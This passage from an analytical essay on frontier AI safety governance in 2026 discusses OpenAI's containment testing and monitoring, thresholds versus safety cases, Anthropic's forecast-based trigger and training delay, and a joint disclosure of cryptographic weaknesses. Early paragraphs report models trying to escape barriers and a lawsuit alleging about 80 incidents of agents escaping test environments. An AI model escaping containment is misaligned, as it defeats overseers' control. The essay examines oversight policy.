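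According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI tests its barriers by having teams of its own models try to escape them, and it does not claim that escape is impossible. It also monitors all use of its most advanced models by researchers and staff. Any employee can propose that OpenAI make an incident public, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group.

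Outsiders have begun to check more of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on November 16 that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Two days later, EconoTimes reported that California's attorney general had sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards. The number may combine trivial cases with serious ones. If it is roughly right, escapes were common enough that OpenAI could have measured its response to them long before July.

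### What is still tied to particular threats

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's new practices as still a work in progress. It proposed that developers should have to document the safety of a large reinforcement learning run before continuing it, ideally in a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

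Moving from thresholds to safety cases would reverse the burden of proof. Under a threshold, training goes ahead unless a test shows a listed danger, while under a safety case it waits until the developer has shown that the run is acceptably safe. The change would help with threats that are hard to measure, but developers would still need a list, because the people who write a safety case must think of what could go wrong. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and its first guidelines fall short of them.

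OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still assesses the three categories that OpenAI tracked in 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two new models, was rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two.

Many of the safeguards after release are also specific to particular threats. OpenAI runs separate filters for help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons. It offers stronger abilities to vetted users through one program for cyber defenders and another for life scientists. Investigators look for accounts involved in either kind of misuse, people trying to copy the model's abilities, and misbehavior by the model itself.

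These measures would be hard to make general. A filter has to distinguish a dangerous question about a virus from a medical student's homework, which takes knowledge of biology. A rule that blocked anything potentially dangerous would make the model useless to doctors and security staff. Developers can isolate a research model regardless of what it is working on because it has no outside customers. This is probably why OpenAI's safeguards are most general in research and become more specific after release.

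The company is organized the same way. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up its preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff for each subject. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but agrees that separate leaders handle cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, and says they all report to its head of safety. This arrangement puts experts in charge of each listed threat, but it could repeat the Pentagon's mistake of having too few people look across programs, unless the head of safety has the staff to do that.

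### Anthropic meets a threshold on expectation

Anthropic's November decisions concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Under the company's policy, a model can meet the threshold for this through acceleration that Anthropic has either observed or expects. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what its current models had done.

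The original if-then commitments did not depend on forecasts, but in this case the trigger was a forecast. Acting on a forecast gives a company more time to build safeguards that take a long time to develop. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can check a test, and a less cautious company could avoid adding safeguards by predicting that they won't be needed.

Some evidence also came from observation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* had estimated five days earlier that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. METR had access to internal data, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers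 move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the case on trust, whichever way Anthropic met the threshold.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research.

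Like OpenAI's August measures, these mostly allow more time for safeguards that help against several threats. They are also discretionary. Nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted the six-week delay from its policy, or would have grounds to object if the next one lasted only six days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Six weeks may help Anthropic's engineers considerably, but a postponement of two or three days is almost no help to a government that needs 18 months to pass a law.

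### The December statement on cryptography

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government before publishing the statement. They did not name the algorithms or describe their methods, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. The news outlet The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use.

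The lists covered this event only loosely. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe a model that attacks computer systems, either for a malicious user or on its own initiative. In this case, the model had produced knowledge that would stay dangerous even if the company deleted the model. Filters and isolation can't help once staff have the result. Two companies made such discoveries separately, so others probably will too. Keeping the methods secret therefore gains time but does not solve the problem.

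The solution is to replace the weak algorithms. Planners were unusually lucky that governments already had newer standards unaffected by the discoveries. Cryptographers had developed these "post-quantum" standards to counter a different threat, future quantum computers that could break older codes. Both companies brought their own switch to the new standards forward to the first half of 2027. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch.

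A defense built for one named threat also worked against another that few of its designers had in mind. Threat-based planners have always hoped for this, but that hope had failed for the Pentagon's support units in Somalia. The defense worked here because both threats attack the same thing, and it removes the weakness no matter who finds it. Organizations that had already switched were protected before they knew about the discovery, while those that had delayed because quantum computers seemed far away now have to hurry.
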